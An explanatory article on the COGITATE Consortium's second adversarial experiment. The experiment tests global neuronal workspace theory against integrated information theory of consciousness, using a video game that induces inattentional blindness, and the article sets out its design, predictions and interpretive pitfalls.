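# The COGITATE Consortium's second experiment: testing two theories of consciousness with a video game

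## The two theories and why a second experiment was needed

The COGITATE Consortium, an international group of laboratories, designed its second experiment to test two rival theories of consciousness against each other: global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) and integrated information theory (IIT). The experiment examines what happens in the brain when a person notices, or fails to notice, something in plain view. Volunteers play a demanding video game while faces and objects appear in the background, and scanners and sensors record their brain activity.

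Consciousness here means subjective experience, what it is like for someone to see a face or feel a pain. Researchers cannot observe it from outside and mostly infer it from what people report. They can look for its neural correlates, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) define in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* as the minimal neuronal mechanisms jointly sufficient for a specific experience. When a person sees a face and presses a button, the brain handles the incoming signal, produces the experience, and then remembers, decides and moves. Because the mechanisms must be minimal, only the activity that makes up the experience counts as its correlate, and that activity is difficult to separate from the rest.

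### The theories in outline

GNWT's leading proponent in the collaboration is Stanislas Dehaene, a cognitive neuroscientist at the Collège de France in Paris. On his account, the brain processes most information unconsciously, in many specialised circuits that run in parallel. Information becomes conscious when it enters a "workspace", a network of neurons whose long connections link prefrontal cortex (the front part of the frontal lobe) with parietal cortex and high-level sensory areas. The network amplifies the information and broadcasts it across the brain. This happens when activity crosses a threshold and suddenly surges, about 250 milliseconds or more after a stimulus appears. Proponents call this surge ignition. In his February 2026 lecture *La "distillation" des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene describes ignition as a phase transition. A particular subset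 of workspace neurons fires together for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, and that subset determines what the person is conscious of.

The surge does not have to last as long as the experience. Once the surge has updated the brain's internal model of the scene, the workspace is available for other thoughts, and a new ignition is needed only when something changes. The workspace also takes in very little at a time, so even a strong stimulus can fail to enter when other content occupies the workspace.

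IIT begins from experience and works back to the brain. Its proponents in the collaboration are Giulio Tononi and Melanie Boly of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Christof Koch of the Allen Institute in Seattle. They list five properties that they take every conceivable experience to have, such as existing for its subject and being a unified whole, and ask what a physical system would need in order to have matching properties. Their answer concerns the system's cause-effect structure, meaning how its units, such as neurons, affect one another. A quantity written Φ (phi) measures how irreducible this structure is to the structures of the system's separate parts. The theory's central claim is that an experience is identical to the cause-effect structure that its physical substrate specifies, so information doesn't have to be broadcast for a person to experience it. Each thing a person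 experiences, such as a face or its place in the visual field, corresponds to a part of that structure.

IIT's proponents expect this substrate to lie mainly in a "posterior hot zone" of parietal, occipital and lateral temporal regions, because the back of the cortex has dense, grid-like local connections that should yield high Φ. Prefrontal cortex might contribute something, but they hold that people can be conscious without it. Because IIT treats the experience and the structure as identical, the substrate has to persist for as long as the experience does.

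### Agreeing on the test beforehand

For years, supporters of each theory ran their own experiments and gathered evidence for it. An adversarial collaboration is meant to change this by having people with competing views agree on a design and record their predictions before anyone collects data. They preregister the study by depositing a dated copy of the design and predictions in a public archive, where later changes are visible.

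Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, who were committed to neither theory, led the work. They designed two experiments with the theorists, who endorsed the predictions in advance, and theory-neutral laboratories collected and analysed the data. Under the preregistration, a theory could pass, fail or be "challenged", meaning that the result was unfavourable but might stem from the limits of the method. Melloni and colleagues at first left many details of the analysis open, planning to settle them on one part of the data and then apply them unchanged to the part nobody had yet examined.

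Current methods can hardly test the mathematical or computational core of either theory, which limits what these experiments can establish. The consortium instead tests where and when each theory's proponents expect to see evidence of that core in the brain. If a prediction fails, they can therefore give up the anatomical claim and keep the theory. Chis-Ciure (2026) argues in *No Support Beyond Reach* that successes must be limited in the same way, so that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that its failure would have damaged. If IIT's proponents would have responded to a failure by revising their view of posterior cortex, a success supports that view and not Φ. Chis-Ciure's complaint about the first experiment is that the preregistration specified what counted as a pass or a fail, but not which part of the theory each result would count for or against. The second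 experiment's predictions also concern brain regions and timing, so the same limit applies to it.

### The first experiment

The consortium's first experiment used pictures that should be easy to see. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, showed 256 people a sequence of large, clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and "false fonts" (meaningless letter-like symbols). Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants watched for two targets at a time. In some blocks the targets were a particular face and a particular object, which made faces and objects relevant to the task and letters and false fonts irrelevant. In other blocks the roles were reversed. Brain activity that reflects consciousness itself should appear whether or not the picture matters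 to the task. The teams recorded 120 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygenation and is precise in space, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks magnetic fields and is precise in time. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside the skull for medical reasons.

The results matched some of each theory's predictions. In the patients, a classifier trained on activity from posterior cortex told faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy for roughly as long as the picture lasted, which fits IIT. With prefrontal activity it reached about 70% (chance was 50%), and only between about 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the picture appeared, which fits GNWT. But GNWT's proponents had also predicted a second ignition when the picture vanished, and Ferrante and colleagues mostly found none. They also could not consistently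 decode from prefrontal cortex which way a face was turned, although a viewer would ordinarily be said to see that. IIT's proponents had predicted that early visual areas would stay synchronised with the areas specialised for faces or objects while the picture was in view. The recordings showed no such sustained synchrony, and this was the main problem for IIT.

### What the first experiment could not show

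All of these comparisons assume that participants consciously saw every picture. The consortium checked this in a separate control experiment, where a surprise memory test showed that people had been aware of the task-irrelevant pictures too. A memory test can show that someone saw a picture at some point, but not for how long. And if participants saw every picture, the experiment had no unseen pictures to compare with the seen ones.

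Dehaene made this point in the supplement to *Adversarial testing* (2025) and repeated it in his 2026 lecture. Because the design did not contrast conscious with non-conscious conditions, he wrote, it was "impossible to decide which of the activations reflected conscious versus non-conscious processing". Visual neurons go on responding selectively when a person is not paying attention, and even under general anaesthesia. GNWT's proponents would therefore expect sustained posterior activity from unconscious processing, so it cannot count as distinctive support for IIT. Dehaene has an interest in this argument because it neutralises IIT's best result, but he is right about the design. The same problem weakens the evidence for his own theory, because without unseen pictures nobody can tell whether the short prefrontal burst marks the start of awareness or some process that would have occurred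 anyway.

He also doubted that participants stayed aware of each picture for its full duration. He suggested that they probably noticed it and then thought about something else, which would explain both the short burst and the missing response at the end. In the lecture, Dehaene cited a 2026 follow-up study he did with Melloni and two colleagues, in which people had to make a quick decision about a sound while pictures came and went. A picture's appearance slowed the decision, even when the picture required no response, but its disappearance had very little effect. This fits the idea that a picture occupies the workspace only briefly. However, the result is evidence about consciousness only if one already accepts GNWT's premise that consciousness causes the delay.

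In the same supplement, Boly, Koch and Tononi took the first experiment's results as a sign that local changes in posterior cortex are enough to change what a person experiences, without any global broadcast. They suggested that the missing synchrony might be due to sparse electrode coverage, since there were only 12 electrodes in early visual cortex, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex.

### Hiding a stimulus without weakening it

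To compare seen with unseen stimuli, an experimenter needs stimuli that people miss. The usual method is to make them hard to see, either by lowering their contrast until they are barely visible or by masking them, which means flashing them briefly and following them at once with another pattern. Both methods weaken or cut short the visual signal. If a masked face produces less prefrontal activity than a clear one, the cause could be the loss of awareness or the reduced signal. Experimenters can lessen this problem by holding the stimulus constant at the threshold of visibility and sorting the trials by what people report, but then even the seen stimuli are faint or brief, and little like what people see in ordinary life.

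Inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a plainly visible stimulus because attention is occupied elsewhere, offers a way round this. In the best-known demonstration, which the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris published in 1999, many people counting basketball passes in a film failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the players. Both those who noticed the gorilla and those who missed it watched the same film. The Cogitate Consortium explains in its *Overview of COGITATE* that it based the second experiment on inattentional blindness because this makes stimuli go unseen under fairly natural conditions without degrading the physical input.

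Brain research needs many repetitions, which the classic demonstrations of inattentional blindness make difficult, because people start looking for anything odd once an experimenter asks whether they noticed it. Pitts had earlier studied the effect by dividing a session into phases. Participants did a distracting task while shapes appeared behind it, answered questions about the shapes, and then repeated the task knowing the shapes were there. Pitts compared whole phases and, as Dehaene observed, could not be sure that a participant was aware of the shape on any given trial. A sufficiently absorbing video game should let the experimenter ask occasionally without ending the blindness, so that the same person sees some faces and misses others within one session.

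Inattention can make people miss a face without any change to the stimulus, but a noticed face may have received more attention than a missed one, and attention can strengthen processing that never becomes conscious. Researchers also have to ask people what they saw to sort trials into seen and unseen, and the neural difference between the two can include activity that leads up to an experience or follows from it. Melloni and colleagues planned the experiments as a pair because of these problems. The first experiment separated perception from the task but had no unseen stimuli. The second includes them, though it requires reports.

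### From the design to the first results

The project began in March 2018, when a small group met in Seattle to identify where the theories' predictions differ. The three leaders preregistered both experiments and spent 2019 on pilot studies of behaviour and eye movements. Then the pandemic closed laboratories. According to Pitts, the teams collected the second experiment's data in 2020 and 2021. Some recording probably continued after that, because Melloni and colleagues reported in the protocol they submitted in November 2021 that data collection for the whole project was about half complete.

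Work on the second experiment then paused while the consortium finished the first, whose results it released as a preprint in June 2023 and published in *Nature* on 30 April 2025. According to the Cogitate Consortium's web page *Adversarial testing*, the team issued two new preregistrations for the second experiment, one for fMRI and one for MEG, before *Nature* accepted that paper. The team presented the second experiment's first results on 8 July 2025, at the annual conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC). Dehaene gave his Paris audience a brief look at them in February 2026. A conference poster by Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues, *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, followed in May 2026.

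The consortium has planned three papers on the experiment for 2026 and 2027. None was on its *Publications* page at the end of July 2026, and no preprint or journal article had appeared by early December. So far, all the findings from the brain recordings come from conference posters, abstracts and talks.

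## How the video game separates seen from unseen stimuli

The player controls an orb at the bottom of the screen. Discs fall towards it along three tracks, and the player tries to catch those that match the orb's colour and avoid the rest. The game has four worlds of four levels each, and the orb alternates between blue and orange from one world to the next. The software adjusts the difficulty to the player's performance, which keeps both strong and weak players engaged. Players keep their eyes on one spot and follow the discs with peripheral vision.

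Squares rotate in the background. Every 3 to 6 seconds (4 to 7 in the fMRI version), a face or an object appears on one of four of these squares, two on each side. It stays at full contrast for 250 milliseconds and fades over the next 250. To make the pictures easy to see for anyone who attends to them, Melloni and colleagues gave them high contrast and a size of 2.3 degrees of visual angle, slightly more than a thumb's width at arm's length. Scrambled textures, made by superimposing faces and objects, appear at the other three locations at the same time, so a sudden change in the background doesn't by itself reveal the picture. On blank trials the background changes in the same way, but no face or object appears.

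After about one trial in three, or every 9 to 18 seconds, the game pauses as soon as the picture has faded, and a small arrow points to one of the four locations. The participant presses one of two keys to say whether a stimulus was just there. In an awareness probe, the arrow points to where the face or object was. In a catch probe, which follows a blank trial, it points to a location that stayed empty, so the correct answer is "no". Asking right away about a single location is meant to limit forgetting, since a participant who glimpsed a face while chasing a disc may forget it within moments.

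The experimenters tell participants to concentrate on the game and treat the reports as a minor second task. Participants know that pictures will appear and that questions will follow, so the pictures are not unexpected in the way the gorilla was. Pitts and colleagues therefore call the set-up a "dual-task inattention paradigm". A "yes" to a probe means only that the person saw something at that location, not necessarily that they recognised it as a face or an object.

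### The same display with the opposite instruction

In the replay condition, participants watch the same display again, but they ignore the game and look out for the pictures. In four of the eight runs, they press a button when they see a face and do nothing when they see an object. In the other four, the rule is reversed. A trial is a "go" trial if its picture requires a press, and a "no-go" trial if its picture is of the other category.

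In pilot tests, people saw nearly all the pictures under these instructions, which confirms that the game makes them miss so many. The replay also lets researchers separate seeing from responding, since participants see the picture on a no-go trial but don't press anything. Researchers can train a classifier on the replay and test it on the game, where the task is different. One weakness is that only go trials produce a response that proves the person saw the picture. Melloni and colleagues assume that people also saw it on no-go trials.

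Their analysis uses six types of trial. In their labels, "dAT" (distracted attention) stands for the game and "AT" (attended) for the replay.

| Condition | Trial type | Label | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Seen | dAT-seen | A face or object appears and the participant answers "yes" |
| Game | Unseen | dAT-unseen | A face or object appears and the participant answers "no" |
| Game | Blank | dAT-blank | No face or object appears and the participant correctly answers "no" |
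| Replay | Go | AT-seen-go | A picture from the target category appears, which calls for a press |
| Replay | No-go | AT-seen-nogo | A picture from the other category appears, which calls for no press |
| Replay | Blank | AT-blank | No face or object appears |

Players report whether they saw the stimulus only on probed trials, which make up a third of the total. Pitts and colleagues later used a classifier to sort the other trials into seen and unseen.

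### How many trials a participant has to supply

Experimenters can't decide in advance which pictures a player will miss, so the number of seen and unseen trials varies from person to person. The first world contains 50 probes, of which 40 follow a face or object and 10 follow a blank. If the other worlds are the same, a full game has 160 probed pictures and 40 blanks. A participant who reports seeing 40% of the pictures has 64 seen trials, or about 32 faces and 32 objects if both are equally noticeable. That is just above the minimum of 30 per category that Melloni and colleagues set for MEG. Their minimum for fMRI is 20, and they allowed for lowering both if fewer trials gave a good enough signal.

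The same minimum applies to unseen trials, so a participant who sees too many of the pictures can't be included either. Given these figures, a participant's MEG data are usable only if they report seeing between about 38% and 62% of the pictures. For fMRI, the range is 25% to 75%.

The teams screened candidates by having them play the first world. Candidates passed if they reported between 5 and 32 of the 40 pictures and said "yes" to no more than 4 of the 10 blanks. These limits are much looser than the analysis requires. A candidate who reported 5 pictures would, at the same rate, finish the full game with about 20 seen trials, or 10 per category, which is too few for either method. One who reported 32 would have only about 16 unseen trials per category. The limit on blanks is also loose. A candidate who pressed "yes" at random 40% of the time would, on average, report 16 pictures and 4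 blanks, and could pass without seeing anything.

Participants also had to score more than 80% hits and fewer than 20% false alarms in the replay. A person who misses the pictures even when looking for them may have poor eyesight or may not be trying, in which case their misses during the game would be weak evidence about attention.

### Planned samples

Melloni and colleagues planned to record 100 people with fMRI, 100 with MEG and electroencephalography (EEG, which measures voltages on the scalp) together, and 50 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. Two laboratories would each supply half of the fMRI participants, and two others would each supply half of the MEG-EEG participants. They set each laboratory's sample at 2.5 times the usual size in the field and expected to lose about 20% of participants to poor data.

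That would leave about 80 people each for fMRI and MEG-EEG. The comparison of seen with unseen trials could include fewer, especially in MEG-EEG, where the usable range is narrow. Noisy recordings and weak performance can also rule people out.

With 80 people, a simple comparison of each person's seen and unseen trials would have about a 99% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation). Using half the people to develop the analysis and the other half to repeat it lowers this to about 87% in each half. If only 50 of the 100 recruits had usable data, each half would contain 25 people and the chance would fall to roughly two in three, so a failure to replicate would be hard to interpret.

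No results from patients playing the game had appeared by early December 2026. Patients with intracranial electrodes are too rare to pre-screen, so Melloni and colleagues relaxed the performance criteria for them in their plans and said they would adapt or drop the game if patients' behaviour fell outside the expected range. The consortium has released intracranial recordings from 38 patients, which Seedat, Lepauvre and colleagues describe in *Open multi-center intracranial electroencephalography dataset with task probing conscious visual perception*, but those patients did the first experiment's task. The missing results matter because intracranial recordings are precise in both space and time, and they provided some of the first experiment's clearest evidence.

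### What players noticed, and where they looked

In pilot studies by Melloni and colleagues, players saw about half the pictures, though the proportion varied from person to person. The team also found that the game's action and display mostly did not explain which pictures players saw. Lapses of attention are harder to rule out. If people notice faces mainly when they stop paying attention to the game, a difference in brain activity between seen and unseen trials might only reflect that lapse. A long lapse would lower game performance on seen trials, but a short one would not, because a player can glance at the background for a fraction of a second without missing a disc.

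Neither eye movements nor blinks differed systematically between seen and unseen trials in the pilots. The main experiment needs the same check, because a small difference can go undetected in a pilot. Even a small difference in saccades, the eyes' quick jumps between points, could distort the comparison.

Seen and unseen pictures are identical on the screen, but the signal that reaches the brain depends on where the eyes point. The pictures appear 6.4 degrees from the centre, where vision is fairly coarse. If a player's eyes jump towards a face before it fades, the face lands on a part of the retina with sharper vision, and visual cortex receives a better signal. Stronger activity at the back of the brain on seen trials could then come from this better signal, so it would be weaker evidence about awareness.

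Eye movements can also distort measurements of prefrontal activity. The eyes carry an electric charge, so moving them produces voltages and magnetic fields that sensors near the forehead pick up. Planning a saccade also engages the frontal eye fields, which lie at the rear edge of prefrontal cortex. An apparent prefrontal difference between seen and unseen trials could therefore come partly from the eyes or from the brain's control of them.

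How seriously a difference in eye movements would confound the comparison of seen and unseen trials depends on whether the eye movement or the awareness comes first. If people look towards a face because they have noticed it, the eye movement is a consequence of awareness, and researchers need to exclude the related brain activity from the neural correlate. If they notice the face because their eyes happened to move, the trials differed before awareness began. The timing of saccades relative to the picture can help to distinguish these cases, and any analysis that compares seen with unseen trials has to deal with both.

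### Whether "no" means unseen

The game condition relies on taking participants' answers at face value. Nartker and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give a reason to doubt such answers. They ran five online experiments with more than 25,000 people. In the first, volunteers judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the fourth trial a red line appeared at one side, and 107 of the 374 people in the analysis then said they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked to guess which side the line had been on, 64% of those 107 were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

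In the largest experiment by Nartker and colleagues, a coloured shape crossed the screen for several seconds while people counted bouncing squares. People who said they hadn't noticed the shape still did slightly better than chance when asked what shape it was (54.5%) and what colour (52.5%), but not which side it was on. Nartker and colleagues conclude that people in such experiments are cautious about reporting that they noticed something, and suggest more tentatively that they may have been dimly aware of what they denied seeing.

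In the published reviews of the first version of *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, one reviewer estimated how many people who denied noticing the red line may really have seen it. Of the 107 who denied noticing it, 39 chose the wrong side. If those 39 were guessing, about 39 others must have guessed correctly, which leaves 29 who may have seen the line. Counting those 29 as having noticed it lowers the rate of blindness from 29% to 21%, so most of the effect remains. The calculation treats awareness as all-or-nothing, a view Nartker and colleagues reject. In The Transmitter's *Attention not necessary for visual awareness, large study suggests*, Simons, who co-ran the gorilla study and took no part in this one, also says that awareness comes in degrees.

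It is also possible that the correct guesses drew on unconscious processing. Nartker and colleagues think deliberate judgements about a stimulus should count as signs of awareness unless there is a strong reason to think otherwise. But proponents of GNWT expect a good deal of unconscious visual processing, so they need not accept this.

Several features of the video game reduce the problem. Players know what the question is about and answer it many times, whereas Nartker's volunteers each faced one surprise question and had to decide what counted as "unusual". An arrow points to the place in question, and the question comes half a second after the picture appears, so players have less time to forget. Researchers can estimate each player's accuracy from that player's many answers. Nartker and colleagues had to pool thousands of single answers as if they came from one "super subject". The replay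 also checks that people can see the stimulus when they attend to it, a check the reviewer found missing from Nartker's study.

The blanks help too, although less than one might expect. Signal detection theory, a standard framework for analysing such answers, separates how well someone detects a stimulus (sensitivity, written d′) from how ready they are to say "yes" (criterion, written c). Both depend on H, the share of "yes" answers when a stimulus is present, and F, the share when it is absent. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve:

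d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c indicates a leaning towards "no". In Nartker's largest experiment H was 71% and F about 7%, which gives a d′ of 2.0 and a c of 0.45. A player of the video game who said "yes" to 40% of the pictures and 5% of the blanks would have a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about 0.95, and so would look twice as cautious as Nartker's volunteers. To bring c down to zero, this player would have to say "yes" to 60% of the blanks, which would be absurd for someone who saw nothing there. The reviewer made a similar objection to Nartker's figures. If some pictures reach awareness clearly and others not at all, an honest player will still have a positive c. Researchers can therefore use blanks to identify people who say "yes" too freely, but not to establish that a "no" was overcautious.

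A follow-up question could have tested this directly, for instance by asking people who answered "no" to guess whether the picture was a face or an object. But that would have drawn more attention to the pictures, so people would probably have missed fewer of them. Participants don't guess or rate their confidence, and the instruction to concentrate on the game may make them cautious about answering "yes". Nartker and colleagues point out that people may deny noticing something because they worry that admitting it would show they had neglected their main task.

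Counting partly seen pictures as unseen probably blurs the comparison between seen and unseen trials. The reviewer calculated that about 9% of those who denied seeing the moving shape in Nartker's largest experiment knew what shape it was. A player who sees 40% of the pictures has 96 unseen trials, and at the same rate, the player would have partly seen the picture in about nine of them. Nine trials would be too few to create or hide a large difference in brain activity. But if a classifier told unseen faces from unseen objects only slightly better than chance, those few partly seen pictures might account for the result.

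## What each theory predicted, and what would count against it

Those partly seen pictures could matter most for GNWT, because its proponents predicted that prefrontal activity would not distinguish unseen faces from unseen objects during ignition. Melloni and colleagues set out this prediction and the others in their protocol. If the later fMRI and MEG preregistrations set different time windows or thresholds, those replace the protocol's.

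### What GNWT's proponents expect

If the workspace makes a face available to the rest of the brain, prefrontal cortex has to carry information about that face. GNWT's proponents predicted that a classifier could read a picture's category (face or object) and location (left or right half of the visual field) from prefrontal activity between about 300 and 500 milliseconds after the picture appears, on every type of seen trial. A classifier trained on the replay should also work on seen trials in the game, but fail on unseen trials during the same period.

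Some information about an unseen picture may still reach prefrontal cortex briefly, because signals sweep forward from visual areas before awareness begins. GNWT's proponents therefore expect seen and unseen pictures to have similar effects for the first 250 milliseconds, including on decoding. This makes when decoding succeeds as important as whether it succeeds. fMRI can't provide that timing, because the scanner takes one image every 1.5 seconds and blood flow takes several seconds to respond. If a classifier picked out unseen faces from prefrontal fMRI data, GNWT's proponents could attribute the result to the early sweep.

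Prefrontal cortex should also exchange signals with the visual areas that represent the picture, so activity in the two regions should rise and fall in step, which is called synchrony. When someone sees a face, prefrontal cortex should synchronise with the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces. When they see an object, it should synchronise with lateral occipital cortex, which responds strongly to objects. The task may affect how long the synchrony lasts, but not whether it occurs. On unseen trials, GNWT's proponents allow at most a brief burst in the first 300 milliseconds, a "failed ignition".

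Ignition should also appear as stronger prefrontal activity. Melloni and colleagues planned to compare seen and unseen trials in two windows, from 0 to 250 milliseconds and from 250 to 500. GNWT's proponents predicted little or no difference in the first window and more activity for seen pictures in the second. The second window ends just as the game pauses for a question, so the question can't cause the difference.

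Comparing two windows is a crude way to detect a sudden surge, though, because prefrontal activity that grew steadily would also differ more between seen and unseen stimuli in the second window than in the first. To demonstrate a threshold, an experimenter has to vary the stimulus's visibility and find that the response jumps at some point instead of growing in proportion. In his 2026 lecture, Dehaene described an experiment of this kind, in which Michael Cohen, Pitts and colleagues varied the delay between a face and a mask. He counted a jump at about 200 to 300 milliseconds as ignition. By that standard, he could accept a seen-unseen difference that began at 200 milliseconds, even though GNWT's proponents had predicted almost no difference in the window that includes that time.

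They also predicted that prefrontal activity just before a picture appears would be higher when players miss the picture than when they see it, because a workspace full of falling discs may have no room for a face. After the picture appears, the difference should reverse. A general difference in alertness would not easily produce that reversal, but a common step in data analysis could. Researchers often subtract the activity just before a stimulus from the activity after it. If prefrontal activity starts higher on unseen trials, the subtraction alone makes the later response to unseen pictures look weaker. However, it would lower the measured activity in both time windows equally, so comparing the windows offers some protection against this error.

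### What IIT's proponents expect

According to IIT, seeing a face depends on the cause-effect structure of its physical substrate, so it should make no difference whether the person is catching discs or pressing a button. The central prediction is that activity and connectivity in posterior cortex will be similar whenever people see the same category of picture, and different when they see different categories, whatever the task. A picture's category and location should be easiest to decode from posterior areas, and a classifier trained on data from those areas during one task should work on the others.

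The prediction that decoding will be easiest from posterior cortex still allows some decoding from prefrontal cortex. It is also fairly safe, because posterior cortex contains large patches that specialise in faces or objects, which scanners pick up well. A researcher with no theory of consciousness would expect decoding to work best there. For this reason, Dehaene complains of a "considerable asymmetry in the specificity of the theories' predictions". His complaint is about the first experiment, but it applies equally to this prediction in the second.

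The synchrony prediction is harder to meet. A person who sees a face also sees its contours and position, and IIT's proponents hold that the neurons behind these aspects of the experience must affect one another. So they expect the face or object area to synchronise with V1 and V2, the first visual areas of the cortex, on seen trials but not on unseen ones. In the first experiment, the consortium looked for synchrony that lasted as long as the picture and didn't find it. The pictures in the game disappear after half a second, so the synchrony doesn't have to last as long, but now it also has to be absent when the player misses the picture.

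IIT's proponents attribute misses to the state of posterior cortex. They expect the face and object areas to be more excitable, or more synchronised with V1 and V2, before pictures that players see than before pictures they miss. Either result would support IIT, which makes the prediction easier to satisfy. Excitability is also hard to infer from signal strength. In MEG and EEG, a strong rhythm of about ten cycles per second over visual cortex usually accompanies lower excitability, so the result may depend on which frequencies the analysis includes. Both theories could pass this test, since a busy prefrontal cortex and a less excitable visual cortex might contribute to the same miss.

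### Which results would count as failures

The table gives the outcomes that would support or count against each theory. Asterisks mark the tests that Melloni and colleagues call most critical for GNWT or central for IIT.

| Test and measure | Supports GNWT | Counts against GNWT | Supports IIT | Counts against IIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding of category and location, seen trials | Prefrontal decoding at 300–500 ms that generalises across tasks* | No prefrontal decoding, or decoding in only some tasks | Best decoding from posterior cortex, generalising across tasks | Better decoding from prefrontal cortex, or no generalisation in posterior cortex |
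| Decoding of category and location, unseen trials | No prefrontal decoding at 300–500 ms | Prefrontal decoding at 300–500 ms | No explicit prediction | No explicit prediction |
| Patterns of posterior activity and connectivity, seen trials | No distinctive prediction | No distinctive prediction | Patterns that follow the category seen, whatever the task* | Patterns that follow the task instead |
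| Synchrony between regions | Prefrontal cortex with the face or object area, on seen trials in every task* | None on seen trials, or lasting synchrony on unseen trials | Face or object area with V1/V2, on seen trials in every task | None on seen trials, or the same synchrony on unseen trials |
| Strength of activity, seen against unseen | Prefrontal difference | No prefrontal difference | Posterior difference | No posterior difference |
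| Timing of the prefrontal difference (MEG-EEG and intracranial only) | Mainly after 250 ms | As large before 250 ms as after | No prediction | No prediction |
| Activity before the picture | Higher in prefrontal cortex before misses | No difference, or the reverse | Higher posterior activity or synchrony before seen pictures | Neither, or the reverse |

In a chart of possible outcomes, Melloni and colleagues coloured clear failures red and those that might only reflect the limits of the method yellow. Null results are the easiest to attribute to the method. If a prefrontal classifier fails on seen trials, prefrontal cortex may hold no information about the picture, or the sensors may be too coarse to detect it. Dehaene blamed coarse resolution for the first experiment's trouble decoding a face's orientation from prefrontal cortex. IIT's proponents could make the same argument if researchers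 don't find synchrony with V1 and V2.

When an effect appears where a theory's proponents predicted none, it is harder to blame the result on weak methods. Late prefrontal decoding of unseen pictures would therefore count against GNWT, provided that players really hadn't seen them. A failure to decode might only reflect a lack of data, so Melloni and colleagues planned to supplement conventional tests with Bayesian statistics, which can measure evidence for the absence of an effect. They also planned to run the decoding both within preselected regions and across the whole brain, and to count success with either method as evidence that the content is decodable. This makes GNWT's predictions easier to meet on seen trials, where its proponents expected decoding to succeed, and harder to meet on unseen trials, where they expected it to fail.

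### Why the two theories face different tests

The experiment tests GNWT mainly by comparing seen with unseen trials, and IIT mainly by comparing seen trials across tasks. GNWT tries to explain how information gains access to the workspace, so its proponents need trials where access fails. IIT tries to explain what an experience consists of, so its proponents look for what stays the same when the task changes but the experience doesn't.

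The comparison for GNWT works only if "no" means that the player didn't see the picture, while the one for IIT works only if seeing a face during the game is much like seeing one during the replay. The second assumption may not hold, because a face glimpsed while chasing a disc could look vaguer than one the person is searching for. If posterior patterns differed between the two conditions, IIT's proponents could answer that the experiences differed too, which would be hard to check because participants don't rate how clearly they saw each picture.

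Dehaene's objection to the first experiment, that visual areas can respond selectively without awareness, applies to consistent posterior patterns too. He cites a 2020 study in monkeys by Hesse and Tsao, in which neurons in face-selective areas carried information about both the faces the animals consciously perceived and those they did not. To favour IIT over GNWT, the patterns for seen faces should resemble one another more than they resemble the patterns for unseen faces.

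Melloni and colleagues are not entirely consistent about what IIT predicts. In one passage they predict only that posterior activity will differ between seen and unseen trials. In another, they expect the face and object areas to be active on seen trials and inactive on unseen trials. The second prediction is much easier to falsify, because weak activation of the face area by unseen faces would contradict it but would still fit the first.

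### Whether reporting explains a prefrontal difference

If prefrontal cortex is more active when players see a face than when they miss it, GNWT's proponents would take this as a sign of ignition. IIT's proponents said in advance that this result wouldn't refute their theory, because players have a second task, detecting and reporting pictures. A player who sees a face has to remember it and prepare to answer "yes", and prefrontal cortex may do this without contributing to the experience. Finding no prefrontal difference would therefore count against GNWT, but finding one wouldn't count against IIT.

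Some evidence supports this objection. In a 2014 study that Dehaene discusses, Frässle and colleagues showed each eye a different image, so people's perception switched between the two. Frontal activity accompanied the switches when people reported them, but fell significantly when people made no reports and the researchers inferred the switches from eye movements and pupil size. Dehaene replies that the method may have been too insensitive, and that the activity reflected the switches rather than what people saw.

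He also points out that players in the video game don't get the question until 500 milliseconds after the picture appears, and argues that reporting can't affect the brain's response before then. Reading the arrow and pressing the key can't, but players know that a question may follow any picture, so they can decide that they saw something and start holding it in memory well before the arrow appears. The delay helps even less with fMRI, because the slow blood response mixes the effects of the picture with those of the question and the answer.

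Most pictures in the game have no question after them. These trials allow a cleaner comparison because a question can't distort later brain activity, though players may still prepare for one. *Exploring the role of attention in access to consciousness* (Gennadiy, 2024), a project entry in the consortium's registry, proposes to find electrical markers of awareness on trials with questions and use them to study the trials without. The project also uses early brain responses to test when attention affects whether a player sees the picture. This matters for GNWT's timing prediction because the theory's proponents could attribute an early difference between seen and unseen trials to attention.

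GNWT's decoding prediction gives its proponents a better reply. It concerns what prefrontal cortex represents, not how active it is. If a classifier could use prefrontal activity during the game to distinguish seen faces from seen objects, preparing the answer wouldn't explain the difference, because players answer "yes" to both. If the same classifier also worked on the replay, the activity that distinguishes faces from objects would not depend on the demands of the game.

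The replay is a weaker control than this suggests, because the picture's category determines whether the participant should press a button. Even on a no-go trial, they have to recognise the category to know not to press, so it is still relevant to the task. Within a single run, category and response are perfectly linked, so a classifier could learn to tell pressing from holding back instead of faces from objects. Reversing the rule in half the runs lets researchers break that link, but participants still have to judge the category on every trial. A classifier trained on the replay might learn to detect the judgement "this is a face", and it would also work on data from the game if players made the same judgement about the faces they noticed.

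Location has the opposite role. Players in the game need to know where a picture was, because the arrow marks the one place they are asked about, while in the replay they press for a target wherever it appears. Each feature therefore determines the response in only one condition. Finding prefrontal codes for both features in both conditions would be more persuasive than finding either code alone. But a location code could also reflect shifts of attention, or the eye movements that already complicate measurements of prefrontal activity.

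In both conditions, participants have a reason to care about the pictures they see. The first experiment also included pictures they had no reason to care about, and prefrontal cortex briefly encoded those. GNWT's proponents can cite that result alongside any success in this experiment. They also rely on recordings from monkeys. Dehaene describes work in which he and his colleagues decoded the identity of pictures from neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex, without any report, even when five pictures appeared within half a second. At that pace the monkeys had little time to think about each picture, but they also may not have been aware of every one. If they weren't, the decoding would be awkward for GNWT, which holds that unseen content should not reach the workspace.

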